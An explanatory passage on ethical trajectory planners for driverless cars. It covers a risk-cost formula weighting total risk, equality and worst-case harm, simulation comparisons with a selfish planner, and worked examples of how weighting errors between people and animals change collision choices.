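Some planners for driverless cars simply minimise risk. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes one that gives each possible path a risk value and picks the lowest. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Maximilian Geisslinger and two co-authors, combines several principles instead. This planner normally adds up a path's costs for risk, discomfort and delay, but it counts only risk if every path is too dangerous. Apart from a reduction for people who are responsible for the danger, the risk cost of a path is

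risk cost = *w*ᴮ × average risk + *w*ᴱ × average difference in risk + *w*ᴹ × (worst possible harm)ᵞ

A road user's risk is the expected harm from a collision, where harm is measured from 0 to 1. The first term reduces total risk, the second spreads it evenly, and the third protects whoever could be hurt worst, however unlikely the collision. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, makes the third term smaller. With γ = 2, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.09. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it exceeds only if no path stays within that limit.

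The researchers ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave the car about the same risk as the selfish one did, and gave other road users much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The results for actual collisions were less clear, since total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners and there were few accidents to compare. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the reduction for responsibility.

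They gave all the principles equal weight as an example and did not recommend particular values. Equal weights can have an odd result. Suppose two paths are equally quick and comfortable, and the worst possible harm is the same on both:

| Risks to three road users | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 2%, 1% | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 3%, 3%, 3% | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 |

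The planner prefers the second path, although it is worse for two people and better for nobody. This violates another of Baum and Slavkovik's conditions, that an outcome cannot be worse overall if it is worse in no respect. A lower weight for equality would avoid the problem here.

### How an error in one weight spreads

The methods also react differently when the machine gets one party's weight wrong. Suppose a vehicle can swerve left into ten dogs, or right into ten other dogs and a person. Each dog has a harm size of 5 and a weight of 0.3, which gives a weighted harm of 1.5, and the person has a weighted harm of 4. Every method should choose left. Now suppose the vehicle mistakes one dog on the left for a person, which raises that dog's weighted harm to 5.

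| Method | Left and right without the error | Left and right with the error | Choice with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 15.0 and 19.0 | 18.5 and 19.0 | Left |
| Rank people above animals | 0 and 4.0 | 5.0 and 4.0 | Right |
| Worst single harm | 1.5 and 4.0 | 5.0 and 4.0 | Right |
| Add harms of at least half the largest | 0 and 4.0 | 5.0 and 4.0 | Right |

Only the vehicle that adds everything still makes the right choice. For the others, one misjudged dog outweighs a real person, and the remaining dogs make no difference. The error still raises the left total by 3.5, however many dogs there are, but adding helps because totals for large groups often differ by more than an error about one party. If the person's harm were 3 instead of 4, adding would also lead to the wrong choice.

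The opposite mistake is especially dangerous when the vehicle ranks people above animals. Suppose it must either hit a child, with a harm of 3, or bruise an adult, with a harm of 0.1. If it classifies the child as an animal, her weighted harm falls to 0.9. The other three methods still protect her, but under the ranking the vehicle hits her to save the adult from a bruise.

Small errors in weight affect a ranking less than a sum, provided they leave each party in the right class. In a ranking, giving one dog a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.3 has no effect unless the harms to people are equal. A sum includes every such error, and the errors tend to cancel out only if they are independent. If every dog is given a weight of 0.3 when it should be 0.5, the total for ten dogs that each suffer a harm of 5 is too low by 10 × 5 × 0.2 = 10, and the error grows with each additional dog.
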